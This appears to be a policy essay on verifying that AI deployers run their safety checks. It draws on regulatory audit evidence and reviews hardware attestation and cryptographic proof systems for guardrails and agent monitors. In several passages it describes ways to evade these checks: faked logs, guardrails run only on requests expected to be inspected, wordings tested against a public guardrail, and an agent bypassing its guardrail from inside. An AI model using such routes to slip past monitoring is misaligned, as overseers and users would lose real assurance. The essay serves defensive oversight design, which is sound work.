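Verra's oversight is more thorough than Gujarat's old system, and since 2024 it has included a scorecard for auditors. But Giles points out that registries earn more when they issue more credits, so Verra shares the interest of the auditors' clients in a generous result. The engineering colleges in Gujarat had no such stake, because they never did the routine audits of these plants.

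Under Gujarat's permanent scheme, plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price and without choosing the auditor, so the scheme doesn't need the other source of funding that Verra asks about. Audits of carbon projects may vary too much for a single flat fee, as Verra argues, but a regulator could set different fees for different kinds of project. Illinois, by contrast, will have large AI developers hire their own auditors.

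Randomly assigning a new auditor each year is inefficient when the work is complicated, because each one might need weeks to learn how a bank's gateway routes its traffic. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. But returning teams reported fewer violations in the factory audits, which is a reason not to make assignments too long.

Even an auditor with every reason to be honest can report only what it can see. India's rules let auditors enter a site, take samples and demand documents, but only for audits assigned by a government body. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not assess its safeguards because the agreed questions did not cover them. An auditor that saw only a bank's settings page would be similarly limited.

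## What do random inspections change?

A government safety inspection seems to cut injuries at a dangerous workplace by about 9 per cent, even when the regulator picks the workplace at random. Two American studies found nearly the same reduction using different methods. There is much less evidence that random inspections improve firms that aren't inspected. When a regulator in Gujarat doubled its inspections of some polluting plants, those plants complied only slightly better.

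### A lottery in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some firms in hazardous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were not chosen. Relative to the comparison firms, injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. These estimates are very uncertain because the sample was small. The published 95 per cent intervals, converted from logarithms, run from about 2 to 16 per cent for injuries and from about 8 to 40 per cent for costs.

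The lottery matters because inspectors usually go where something has just gone wrong. Suppose a factory normally has four injuries a year, but has nine in one bad year and then returns to four. If an inspector came after the bad year, the visit would seem to have prevented five injuries, even though the factory had probably just had bad luck. A lottery is no more likely to pick a factory after a bad year than after a good one.

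CLEAR, the US Labor Department's service for reviewing research, nevertheless rates the study's causal evidence only "moderate". The researchers knew which firms the regulator had randomly drawn, but not the full list it had drawn them from, so they couldn't compare the firms that were drawn with those that weren't. Instead, they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and part of the state. Inspectors had some discretion over which of the drawn firms to visit, so some of the comparison firms may have been drawn but not inspected. If inspectors tended to skip a particular kind of firm, the differences between the two groups would not be due to chance alone.

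In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) called the study a randomised controlled trial, which overstates its rigour. But injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, so CLEAR's middling grade seems about right.

### Why the researchers avoided employers' logs

The California study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' own logs, which would have been misleading because inspectors often find gaps in them and make the employer keep fuller records. Levine told Congress that in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after OSHA fined a few such plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

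Suppose a factory has 100 injuries before an inspection and 91 after it. If the employer logs half of the injuries before the inspection and 80 per cent afterwards, logged injuries rise from 50 to 73. If workers claim compensation for 70 per cent of injuries throughout, claims fall from 70 to 64. Claims miss many injuries, but they can still show the change because an inspection gives people little reason to file more or fewer claims.

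An AI regulator would face the same difficulty. A deployer that extends its output check to streamed answers after an inspection will record more harmful answers, even if its chatbot has improved. The regulator would have to judge improvement by other evidence, such as customers' complaints or its own tests.

The researchers also checked whether inspections harmed the firms and found no detectable harm. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6 per cent of the comparison firms, a difference that could easily be chance. They detected no loss of sales either, but that result is much less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval around the estimate runs from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent.

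In Insurance Journal's *Safety Inspections Don't Hurt Businesses* (2012), Joe Trauger of the National Association of Manufacturers objected that any jobs lost to regulation would have been lost before the inspector arrived. This is a fair point about firms that already obey the rules, and Levine acknowledged that the study didn't measure their costs. It applies less well to firms that made changes because of an inspection, since those changes caused no visible job losses.

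### The federal lottery

For a later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel had the full list of eligible workplaces, which the California researchers lacked. Each year OSHA made one list of the roughly 3,500 surveyed workplaces with the highest injury rates and a second of about 7,000 with the next highest. Local offices that couldn't visit them all entered the number of inspections they could manage, and software drew that many workplaces at random. The study found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction.

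Johnson and colleagues report in their appendix that being chosen in the lottery had a smaller effect, about 3.5 per cent, because many chosen workplaces were never inspected and many others were inspected later. Over the five years, the share of workplaces inspected differed between the two groups by about 50 percentage points on average. Dividing 3.5 by 0.5 gives a reduction of about 7 per cent per inspection, somewhat below the researchers' own estimate.

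Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, was more cautious about an earlier version. That version found 3 per cent fewer injuries among chosen workplaces and 4 per cent fewer, or 0.8 injuries, among those inspected. The funder called this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence", since chance would produce such a result about 7 per cent of the time. The inspections still look cheap. Each cost OSHA about $3,400, which comes to $1,400 per serious injury avoided on the published estimate and $4,250 on the earlier one. The researchers put the cost of one serious injury to society at about $54,000. (None of these figures include what employers spent on improvements.)

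The federal study relied on injury counts from employers, a weakness the California study avoided. An inspected employer might report fewer injuries to avoid another visit. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without any workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor records, and the effect grew slightly, from 3.5 to 4 per cent. This is somewhat reassuring, though OSHA misses a lot of bad record-keeping. I put more weight on the agreement between the studies, since the California study had better injury data and the federal study had a better lottery for choosing which workplaces to inspect.

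Other federal evidence is less consistent. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's main inspection list. Inspections reduced the rate of injuries causing absence, lighter duties or a transfer by about 20 per cent, but only in the first calendar year after the inspection, and mostly in manufacturing. The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* used the same kind of comparison for a single year, and Li and Singleton report that it found a small effect that could be due to chance. They found the same when they limited their own data to that year.

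### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator also assigned the extra visits at random. It cited these plants for violations twice as often, but it punished them no more often than the other plants, and their compliance rose only slightly.

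*Replication Data for The Value of Regulatory Discretion* argues that the extra inspections did little because they were assigned at random, which sent inspectors to the wrong plants. It rejects a lack of real penalties as the explanation, because the regulator often penalised extreme violators and followed up on the extra inspections in the same way as on its usual ones. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose.

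Penalties still matter to this explanation because, as the earlier audit experiment showed, the regulator seldom punished plants that were only slightly over the limit. If 5 plants in 100 are dirty enough for the regulator to punish, doubling the visits to the other 95 doubles their citations but leaves their expected fine at about zero.

Inspections may also have had less effect in Gujarat than in California because many of the Gujarat plants already had regular inspections and knew how the regulator treated ordinary violations. The Californian comparison firms had gone at least two years without an inspection, so that study compared a visit with no visit. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it suggests that an AI regulator would gain more from a deployer's first inspection than from its fourth, at least if the regulator leaves small lapses unpunished.

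### Firms that nobody visited

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 per cent of workplaces a year, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024). A 9 per cent improvement at the inspected workplaces therefore does little for workers in general unless other employers also improve.

Johnson and colleagues looked for such a response in the federal data. Workplaces just above the threshold for a list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below. But among workplaces that weren't inspected, injuries were no lower above the threshold than below it. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because OSHA didn't tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so they didn't know that they faced a higher risk of inspection.

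*Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) found that a random inspection of one workplace reduced the rate of serious injuries at the same company's other workplaces by 2.2 per cent over four years, and by 7.7 per cent at those in the same OSHA region. Companies had a reason to check their other sites, because OSHA can treat the same fault there as a repeat violation. The study detected no effect on neighbouring firms, even those in the same industry and postcode. An inspection of one bank's chatbot might therefore lead that bank to check its other AI systems, but not lead its competitors to check theirs.

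Publicizing one employer's penalty seems to influence its competitors too. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Employers fined just above and just below the cutoff are probably similar, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened around each. A press release led to 73 per cent fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. In a later presentation of the same name, Johnson (2022) reported that employers up to 50 kilometres away improved three-quarters as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them.

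These effects are surprisingly large, since ordinary inspections had no detectable effect on neighbouring firms. The Norwegian regulator's warning letter to importers had no apparent effect either. A press release differs from both because employers learn from it which nearby firm has paid and how much. But OSHA could issue one only after an inspection had led to a heavy fine, so publicity can extend the effect of inspections to other firms but can't replace inspections.

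Publicity also led employers to improve only where unions were strong, probably because organised workers could use it to demand changes. Customers of a bank's chatbot have no union. The nearest equivalent may be a business that buys AI services from a deployer and can cancel its contract, so publicity might work better on companies with a few large customers than on those with millions of small ones.

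### Random or targeted?

Regulators usually get more from each inspection if they choose where to inspect instead of picking at random. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to find the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. Duflo and colleagues' model implies that in Gujarat, an inspection chosen by the regulator reduces pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

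Both estimates come from simulations and relied on random inspections. Without random selection, Johnson and colleagues could not have separated workplaces that improved because of an inspection from those that would have improved anyway. A regulator that stopped inspecting at random would eventually be unable to check whether its targeting still worked. This is a particular concern for AI, where nobody yet knows which deployers skip their checks.

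Targeting can also depend on information from the firms themselves, as OSHA's did. Johnson and colleagues looked for a cluster of reported injury rates just under the threshold, which would suggest that employers were trying to avoid an inspection, and found none. They point out that employers would have struggled to aim for the threshold because it usually changed from year to year and applied to injury rates from two years earlier. If an AI regulator announced that it would inspect every deployer reporting less than 95 per cent coverage, it should expect many deployers to report figures just above that.

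Combining targeted and random inspections avoids some of these problems. Suppose a regulator can inspect 100 of 1,000 deployers a year. It inspects the 70 it most suspects and picks another 30 at random from the remaining 930, so each of those has a 3.2 per cent chance of being inspected. If inspectors always recognise a missing check and the fine is $2 million, the expected fine for skipping the check is about $64,500, slightly more than the $60,000 a year it costs to run. If the regulator instead makes 80 targeted inspections and 20 random ones, the expected fine falls to about $43,500, and a deployer that is confident it isn't a suspect would save money by turning the check off.

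### How many requests to sample

An AI regulator could also draw a random sample of a deployer's requests and find out whether the required check ran on each. Let q be the share of requests on which the deployer skipped the check. The chance that one sampled request was checked is 1 − q, so the chance that all n of them were checked is (1 − q)ⁿ. The sample therefore contains at least one skipped check with probability

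1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Share of checks skipped (q) | Requests needed for a 95% chance of finding a skip | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30.7% | 9 | 13 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For small values of q, the number of requests needed for a 95 per cent chance is about 3 divided by q. This number hardly depends on how many requests the deployer handles, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. When q is 1 per cent, 299 requests are enough whether the deployer handles a million requests a month or a billion.

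The top row is the deployer from earlier examples, whose gateway skipped all streamed answers and some others. A regulator would probably discover this by sampling nine requests, and could measure the deployer's coverage to within about 3 percentage points by sampling 1,000. If a regulator samples 300 requests and finds no skipped checks, it can be 95 per cent confident that a deployer skipped fewer than about 1 per cent, which for a million answers still allows almost 10,000 unchecked ones.

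A regulator can sample far fewer requests if it knows where skips are likely. Suppose streamed answers are only 2 per cent of the traffic and the check fails on half of them, so that q is 1 per cent overall. The regulator needs 299 requests if it samples from all traffic, but only five if it samples only streamed answers. It should still sample some of the other traffic, in case its guess about streaming is wrong.

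Sampling could also make modest fines effective. If a deployer turns off a check that costs $60,000 a year, the first request sampled would reveal this, so any fine above $60,000 would make the check worth running. If the deployer instead faced a 4 per cent chance of an inspection, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 million.

The formula assumes that the regulator draws each request independently from all of the deployer's traffic. Taking 300 requests from one randomly chosen day would break this assumption. If the deployer's filter was off for 42 days of the year, the chance of picking one of those days is 11.5 per cent, and checking more requests from the same day barely raises the chance of finding the lapse. With 300 requests drawn at random from the whole year, the regulator would be almost certain to find it. The regulator also needs a complete list of requests to draw from, because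 a deployer that could leave requests off the list could remove the unchecked ones before the draw.

The deployer must also be unable to predict which requests will be inspected. Because American air monitors ran on publicly known dates, the air was cleaner on those days. A deployer could just as easily run every check only on the requests it expected a regulator to examine. The regulator can prevent this by drawing the sample after the deployer has answered the requests, provided that the deployer can't change the records afterward.

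Finally, the regulator must be able to recognise a skipped check afterwards. If it recognises only a share d of the skips it samples, q in the formula becomes dq. With q at 5 per cent and d at 20 per cent, the regulator must sample 299 requests instead of 59. If the deployer can write a convincing log entry for a check that never ran, d is zero and no sample, however large, will reveal the skips.

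## Can a technical proof show that a safety check ran?

Protected hardware can already prove that a particular guardrail program handled a particular answer, and anyone can verify the proof without access to the deployer's systems. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a chat agent and describe it in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A deployer using it could not easily fake a record of a check that never ran. But a harmful answer can still come with a valid proof, and the deployer decides when to provide a proof.

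### How attestation works

A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If two people each calculate the hash of a guardrail's code and get the same number, they can be confident that they have the same code.

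A trusted execution environment is protected hardware that runs a program in a sealed part of a machine. The machine's owner can switch the program off but can't alter it or read its memory while it runs. When the program loads, the hardware calculates a hash of the program, called the measurement.

The hardware also holds a secret signing key. On request, it signs an attestation, a statement containing the measurement and a short piece of data that the program supplies. The hardware's maker publishes a matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one. Anyone can therefore confirm that the statement came from genuine hardware and that nobody has altered it, and can see which program was running.

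### One answer with a proof attached

Suppose a bank wants to prove that its chatbot's answers pass through a guardrail, without revealing the chatbot's private instructions. Under Proof-of-Guardrail, the bank puts the guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles everything going into or out of the chatbot. The code for both the guardrail and the wrapper is public. The bank loads the wrapper into protected hardware, which records the measurement m. The bank loads the chatbot only after that, so the chatbot doesn't affect m and stays secret.

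When a customer sends a question, x, the wrapper passes it to the chatbot, applies the guardrail and produces a response, r. The wrapper then calculates

d = Hash(x, r)

and the hardware signs m and d together. The customer's software verifies the signature with the maker's public key. It also calculates the hash of the public wrapper, which should equal m, and the hash of the question and response, which should equal d. If everything matches, the wrapper and its guardrail handled that response to that question. Of the four things a deployer may mean by "We have guardrails", the proof establishes that the check ran.

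Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification failed every time, as it should. This is good evidence that they built the system correctly, but weak evidence that it would withstand a skilled attacker, who would look for a way around the hashes instead of changing a file they cover.

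The agent took 25 to 38 per cent longer to write its responses inside the protected hardware. On one set of questions, the average rose from 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Producing a proof took another 0.1 seconds, and verifying it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic machine that could run the agent, mainly because the protected program needs a lot of memory. The difference in dollars is modest because the basic machine costs only about one cent an hour. Over a month, the bill is about $140 instead of $8, excluding the AI models, which ran elsewhere.

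Jin and colleagues turned off streaming to make the guardrail easier to run. A chatbot that streams its answers would need a guardrail that can check text as it appears. The researchers note that such guardrails exist and would work with their system.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Llama Guard 3, the guardrail model that checked for unsafe content, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false. The unsafe messages it missed could still come with a valid proof that the check ran. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

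The deployer may also be trying to defeat its own guardrail. Because the code is public, a dishonest deployer can test wordings in private until it finds some that pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users and still presents a proof. A secret guardrail would be harder to test against, but then customers couldn't tell which program the measurement represented. An auditor could examine the secret code and publish its hash, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

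Part of the check in this experiment ran outside the protected hardware. The wrapper sent text over the internet to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and OpenRouter returned Llama Guard's verdict. An attestation can show that the wrapper was written to contact OpenRouter, but not which model OpenRouter ran. A wrapper that lets text through unchecked when OpenRouter is slow would also pass verification, because that behavior would be part of the measured code, and somebody would have to read the code to find it.

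The private agent is another weak point. The hardware doesn't measure it, so an agent that can run commands might be able to bypass the guardrail from inside. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text instructions, not programs.

In the researchers' demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the signed data included the response but not the question. Suppose a customer asks whether an insured savings account is safe, and the agent replies, "Yes, that is a safe choice." The operator could give the same signed reply to a customer who asked about a speculative token. The full design prevents this by including the question, x, in the hash.

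Requiring the proof to arrive with the answer also prevents an operator from running the guardrail only when somebody asks for a proof. Without that requirement, the operator could send customers unchecked answers and put one through the guardrail later if its proof was requested. This would work because the agent is private, so it could be a script that repeats any text the operator gives it. If the guardrail would have blocked one answer in 1,000, the operator could still produce proofs for the other 999. A regulator that demanded proofs for 300 random answers would have only a 26 per cent chance of picking one that the operator couldn't prove.

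When an answer has no proof, an outsider can't tell whether the guardrail didn't run or the deployer just didn't request an attestation. Nor can an outsider tell from a deployer's 693,000 proofs for a month whether it sent 693,000 answers or a million.

Customers must also trust the hardware. In the experiment this meant trusting Amazon, which measured the program and protected the signing key. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation only moves the trust from the AI company to the chip maker. The risk depends partly on who has physical access to the machine. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) cites recent attacks that extract secrets from protected hardware by attaching equipment to its memory. A bank with its own servers could try this and, if it obtained the signing key, forge proofs. This would be much harder for a bank renting a machine in Amazon's data centre.

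A deployer that can't forge an attestation still controls what gets measured, as does a coal mine operator with tamper-resistant dust cassettes. The deployer can choose a weak guardrail or send some of its traffic around it.

### Does a proof replace an auditor?

Jin and colleagues argue that outside auditors aren't a practical way to check agents that work across many platforms, because no auditor has everyone's trust. They also think it's unrealistic to make developers open their agents to public audits, since the agents' instructions are trade secrets.

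This is persuasive for a small developer's Telegram bot, which may talk to people in dozens of countries and earn less than an audit would cost. It is much less so for a bank, which already answers to a regulator with legal powers. An auditor can also read private material without publishing it, as the outside investigators at OpenAI did, and can learn things that no attestation covers, such as whether anyone followed up on the guardrail's alarms.

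Proof-of-Guardrail still depends on outsiders' judgement. The paper recommends accepting proofs only for "best-practice" guardrails, and expects researchers to identify these through shared benchmarks and attack tests. Most users would have to trust the researchers' judgement. But experts would need to judge each guardrail only once, and the hardware could then show which deployers ran it. That seems a better use of scarce experts than having them read every deployer's logs.

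The deployer also chooses and pays Amazon, which puts Amazon in a similar position to the auditors in Gujarat's old system. I think this is less worrying here because the hardware signs attestations automatically, and Amazon would lose far more if it were caught forging them than it earns from any one deployer.

### Recording every action of an agent

A proof for each answer suits a chatbot, but an agent may take dozens of actions before it answers. Duddu and colleagues built a system called KNOX that records all of these actions inside protected hardware. A planning model first lists the tool calls a task should need. A monitor then compares each call the agent makes with the list, blocks any that don't match, and records the decision.

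The records form a chain. If mᵢ is the hash of record i, the chain's value after that record is

cᵢ = Hash(cᵢ₋₁, i, mᵢ)

Each value depends on the one before, so deleting or reordering a record changes every later value, including the last one, which the hardware signs. A deployer therefore can't remove an embarrassing action from the middle of a completed run. It could still leave out a whole run, or let the agent work on another machine where nothing is recorded.

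KNOX added less than 1 per cent to the running time of agents already inside protected hardware. Duddu and colleagues cite benchmarks that put the overhead of the hardware itself below 7 per cent. Their tests used simulated tools that returned placeholder responses, so the figures may differ in a live business.

The monitor stopped every tool call that departed from the plan. The language model that judged whether the agent's disclosures broke privacy law was less reliable. It blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the three agents, but only 82 per cent of those by the third. Attestation can prove that this check ran and what result it gave, but not that its result was correct.

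KNOX also has a gap in its evidence. The monitor alone prevented only 74 per cent of the forbidden operating-system commands, because some came from inside a tool, where it couldn't detect them. Filters in the operating system stopped the rest. But the attestation doesn't directly confirm that those filters were installed, so an outsider has less assurance about them than about the monitor. Duddu and colleagues leave this gap for future work.

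Records should also show whether a check could block an action. *CAVA* (2026) describes signed receipts for agents' actions with this information, so that a deployer can't claim that a check could have stopped an action when the check only observed it.

### Proofs and tests of the model

Three other methods concern the model more than the guardrail. They differ widely in cost and in whom they require an outsider to trust.

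| Method | What it can establish | What an outsider must trust | Reported cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested guardrail | A known guardrail program handled this answer | The hardware, and any outside service the program uses | 25–38% more delay in writing responses | Working demonstration |
| Attested audit | The model behind this answer got a particular test score | The hardware, and the choice of test | 48 times the price of a GPU in an early prototype | Prototype with a small model |
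| Cryptographic proof | A committed model's arithmetic gives this answer | Mathematical assumptions and correct software | Roughly 40 to 90 times the ordinary computation | Open-source prototypes |
| Outside substitution test | The answers resemble those of the claimed model | A reliable reference copy of the model | Ordinary queries, plus running the reference copy | Usable now, but easy to evade |

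*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run a safety test inside protected hardware. The developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The hardware runs the test and signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model inside protected hardware, each answer carries an attestation that links it to that score. This prevents a company from passing an audit with one model and serving another. But a good score doesn't show that an output filter was on when the customer asked a question, unless the measured program includes the filter.

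The prototype was slow and expensive because its protected hardware had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. It ran a compressed model with 8 billion parameters at under two tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues list, producing the same amount of text cost 48 times as much as on a GPU. They expect a version with protected GPUs to cost perhaps 5 times as much as ordinary use.

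Even that may be too pessimistic. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a model of the same size on a protected GPU. The protection reduced the model's output by 15 per cent when it handled one request at a time, but by less than 3 per cent when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service works. The loss of output is therefore no longer a good reason for a large deployer to refuse attestation, though adapting its software may still take a lot of work.

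### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker. The deployer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. For each answer, the deployer then writes the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and proves that they all hold.

The verifier can check the calculation without repeating it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains a common technique called sumcheck, which turns a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms into n short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover has to give a consistent reply. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a prover that started with a false total will almost certainly fail to keep its replies consistent.

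Producing the proof is the slow part. According to Xia and colleagues, one earlier system took about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented a faster system, FlashProve, on 2 November. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve can prove about 111 tokens a second on one GPU for a model that uses 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Song puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to process the same text, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a similar range.

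FlashProve hides the model's weights, as a company with a private model would insist. But Solberg, who built a competing system, notes that each proof checks only one token by default, and that a reply someone has cut short would pass as complete.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including where it stops. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long to produce as the answer and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model. A deployer with a million such answers a month would pay $64,000 to prove them all, but only about $19 to prove a random sample of 300. Each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a private model. This leak matters less for a guardrail whose weights are already public.

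Both systems also require a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version gave a different most likely next token from the original at 13.7 per cent of positions in a standard text, though its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 83.2 to 81.8 per cent. The deployer has to serve this version to customers, because a proof about a model they don't use would be useless.

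Some researchers reduce the computation needed by proving only part of the calculation. Song's FlashProve-Next checks randomly chosen pieces of it. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random pieces all miss it is (1 − σ)ᵏ. By default, σ is one half and k is 105 for each of three kinds of check. The sample is this large because a dishonest company can secretly generate proofs until one passes. A regulator that drew the sample itself would need far fewer pieces. Even if the company makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, the number Song allows for, its chance of success is only about one in a trillion.

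Under the default setting, a company could get just under half of the computation in every answer wrong and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent takes 691 samples of each kind and about 6.6 times the resources for the proof. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as using a cheaper model, affects nearly all of the computation. That argument is reasonable for detecting a substituted model, but not for checking a guardrail, which may account for only a small share of the computation and would therefore need its own threshold.

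*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that creates a fixed fingerprint of the entire calculation, then reveals only a few randomly chosen parts. Creating the fingerprint took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee for any one answer, so it suits a regulator that can test many answers and punish a company it catches cheating.

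A deployer could use these methods to prove the verdict of a guardrail that is itself a model. But the proof would show only that the guardrail's arithmetic gives "safe" for a certain text. Song points out that such a proof shows that a company holds a valid record of the computation, not which machine performed it. The deployer could calculate the verdict weeks after the customer read the answer, unless it had to hand over a fingerprint of the verdict when it sent the answer.

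### Testing from outside

An outsider can test for a substituted model without the deployer's help by sending questions and comparing the answers with those of a genuine copy. Cai and colleagues tried several such tests and found that a dishonest provider could defeat most of them. Software trained to tell a model's text from that of a compressed version was right about half the time, no better than chance. A statistical comparison of many answers worked better on a large model, but it also did no better than chance when the provider used the compressed version for only 20 per cent of requests.

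A tester who required a provider's answers to match those from a trusted copy of the model exactly would accuse honest companies. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several providers, with the model set to choose its most likely next token every time. The answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each token is more sensitive, but many providers don't reveal them. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

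Newer tests try to measure partial substitution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a service with a reference fingerprint of the advertised model to estimate what share of requests a different model answered. To do the same for a guardrail, a tester would need to know how the chatbot behaves with the guardrail on and off, and usually only the deployer can arrange that comparison.

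## How could deployers' safety checks be verified from outside?

An outsider could sample a deployer's logs to verify how consistently it runs its safety checks, and each sample would cost far less than measuring a factory's waste. It would be harder to get complete logs, protect the customers whose messages are in them, and decide how many skipped checks are too many.

### What carries over from factories and mines

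Software is easier to audit than smoke and wastewater for two reasons. The back-checkers in Gujarat had to measure a different day's pollution because the original emissions were gone. A stored chatbot answer doesn't change, so an auditor can run the same guardrail on it months later. Log entries also take almost no effort to copy, so a regulator can examine thousands of them.

Customer chatbots are also harder to check than Gujarat's plants. Gujarat's regulator knew which plants it was responsible for, but no regulator has a comparable list of every company with a customer chatbot, so it can't pick companies at random. Chat logs, unlike wastewater samples, may contain private information such as account numbers or a customer's medical history.

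AI systems also change faster than the factories in Gujarat, where an auditor who came three times a year measured more or less the same boiler each time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "configuration drift", in which a company relaxes a filter's threshold or swaps in another safety classifier while the model stays the same. They say an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

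There is also no agreed minimum coverage for a chatbot's output check, and no law sets one, whereas Gujarat's plants had legal limits on what they released.

Averages are also less informative for AI than for coal mines. Coal dust scars lungs over years, so a mine's average dust level matters, but a single unchecked command from an AI agent can empty an account. Suppose 2,000 of a bank's 10 million monthly requests are large payments. A random sample of 3,000 requests would have a 55 per cent chance of missing all of them. The regulator should examine all 2,000 large payments separately.

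The older findings about incentives probably apply to AI better than the sizes of the effects do. An AI auditor who hopes for next year's contract has the same reason to be lenient as a pollution auditor did. But the 80 per cent fall in false passes under Gujarat's new rules is not a reliable estimate of what assigned auditors would achieve in AI.

### Who could do the checking

| Verifier | Access | Incentives | Cost |
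|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer or host | Calls to its model, but often not the deployer's own guardrail | Wants to keep a paying customer and avoid blame for misuse | Very low, since it already counts calls for billing |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Has no stake in the deployer's profits, but may lack staff or skill | Public money |
| An assigned auditor | Whatever the law or contract grants | Honest if someone repeats its work and the deployer can't reward it | A fee for each audit |
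| An insurer | Whatever it demands as a condition of cover | Pays for insured harms, but earns premiums from every customer | Part of the premium |
| Users holding proofs | Their own answers only | Want the truth, but have little time to look for it | The deployer's protected hardware |

The developer is best placed to count a deployer's calls to the model, because it bills for each one and the deployer can't easily understate the total. If the developer or a cloud company also hosts the guardrail, it knows whether the guardrail ran. But it would be awkward for a developer to accuse its own customer, so somebody else should judge the deployer's checks.

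A deployer that runs an openly available model on its own servers has no such bill, so the regulator could instead send 300 ordinary-looking requests and look for each one in the deployer's log. If the deployer leaves 1 per cent of its traffic off the log, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the 300 will be missing.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up insurer, already certifies AI agents as well as selling insurance. Its certificate, AIUC-1, involves an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. The accounting firm KPMG reports that it holds the certificate, as do software companies such as Cursor and Harvey. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the agent's seller picks the auditor and decides which agent to certify. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and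 sells the insurance. Its founders reply that lenient certificates would cost them money, because they would have to pay for the losses.

The founders' reply is reasonable when the harm leads to an insurance claim, as when an agent deletes a client's files. It is weaker when victims never trace the harm to the agent, because the insurer then pays nothing. An insurer's certificate is therefore better evidence that an agent avoids costly, visible accidents than that it avoids giving bad advice.

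Users who receive cryptographic or hardware proofs need to trust the fewest people, but each user sees only a tiny part of the traffic, so a regulator still has to find out how many answers the deployer sent without a proof.

### Current proposals and who supports them

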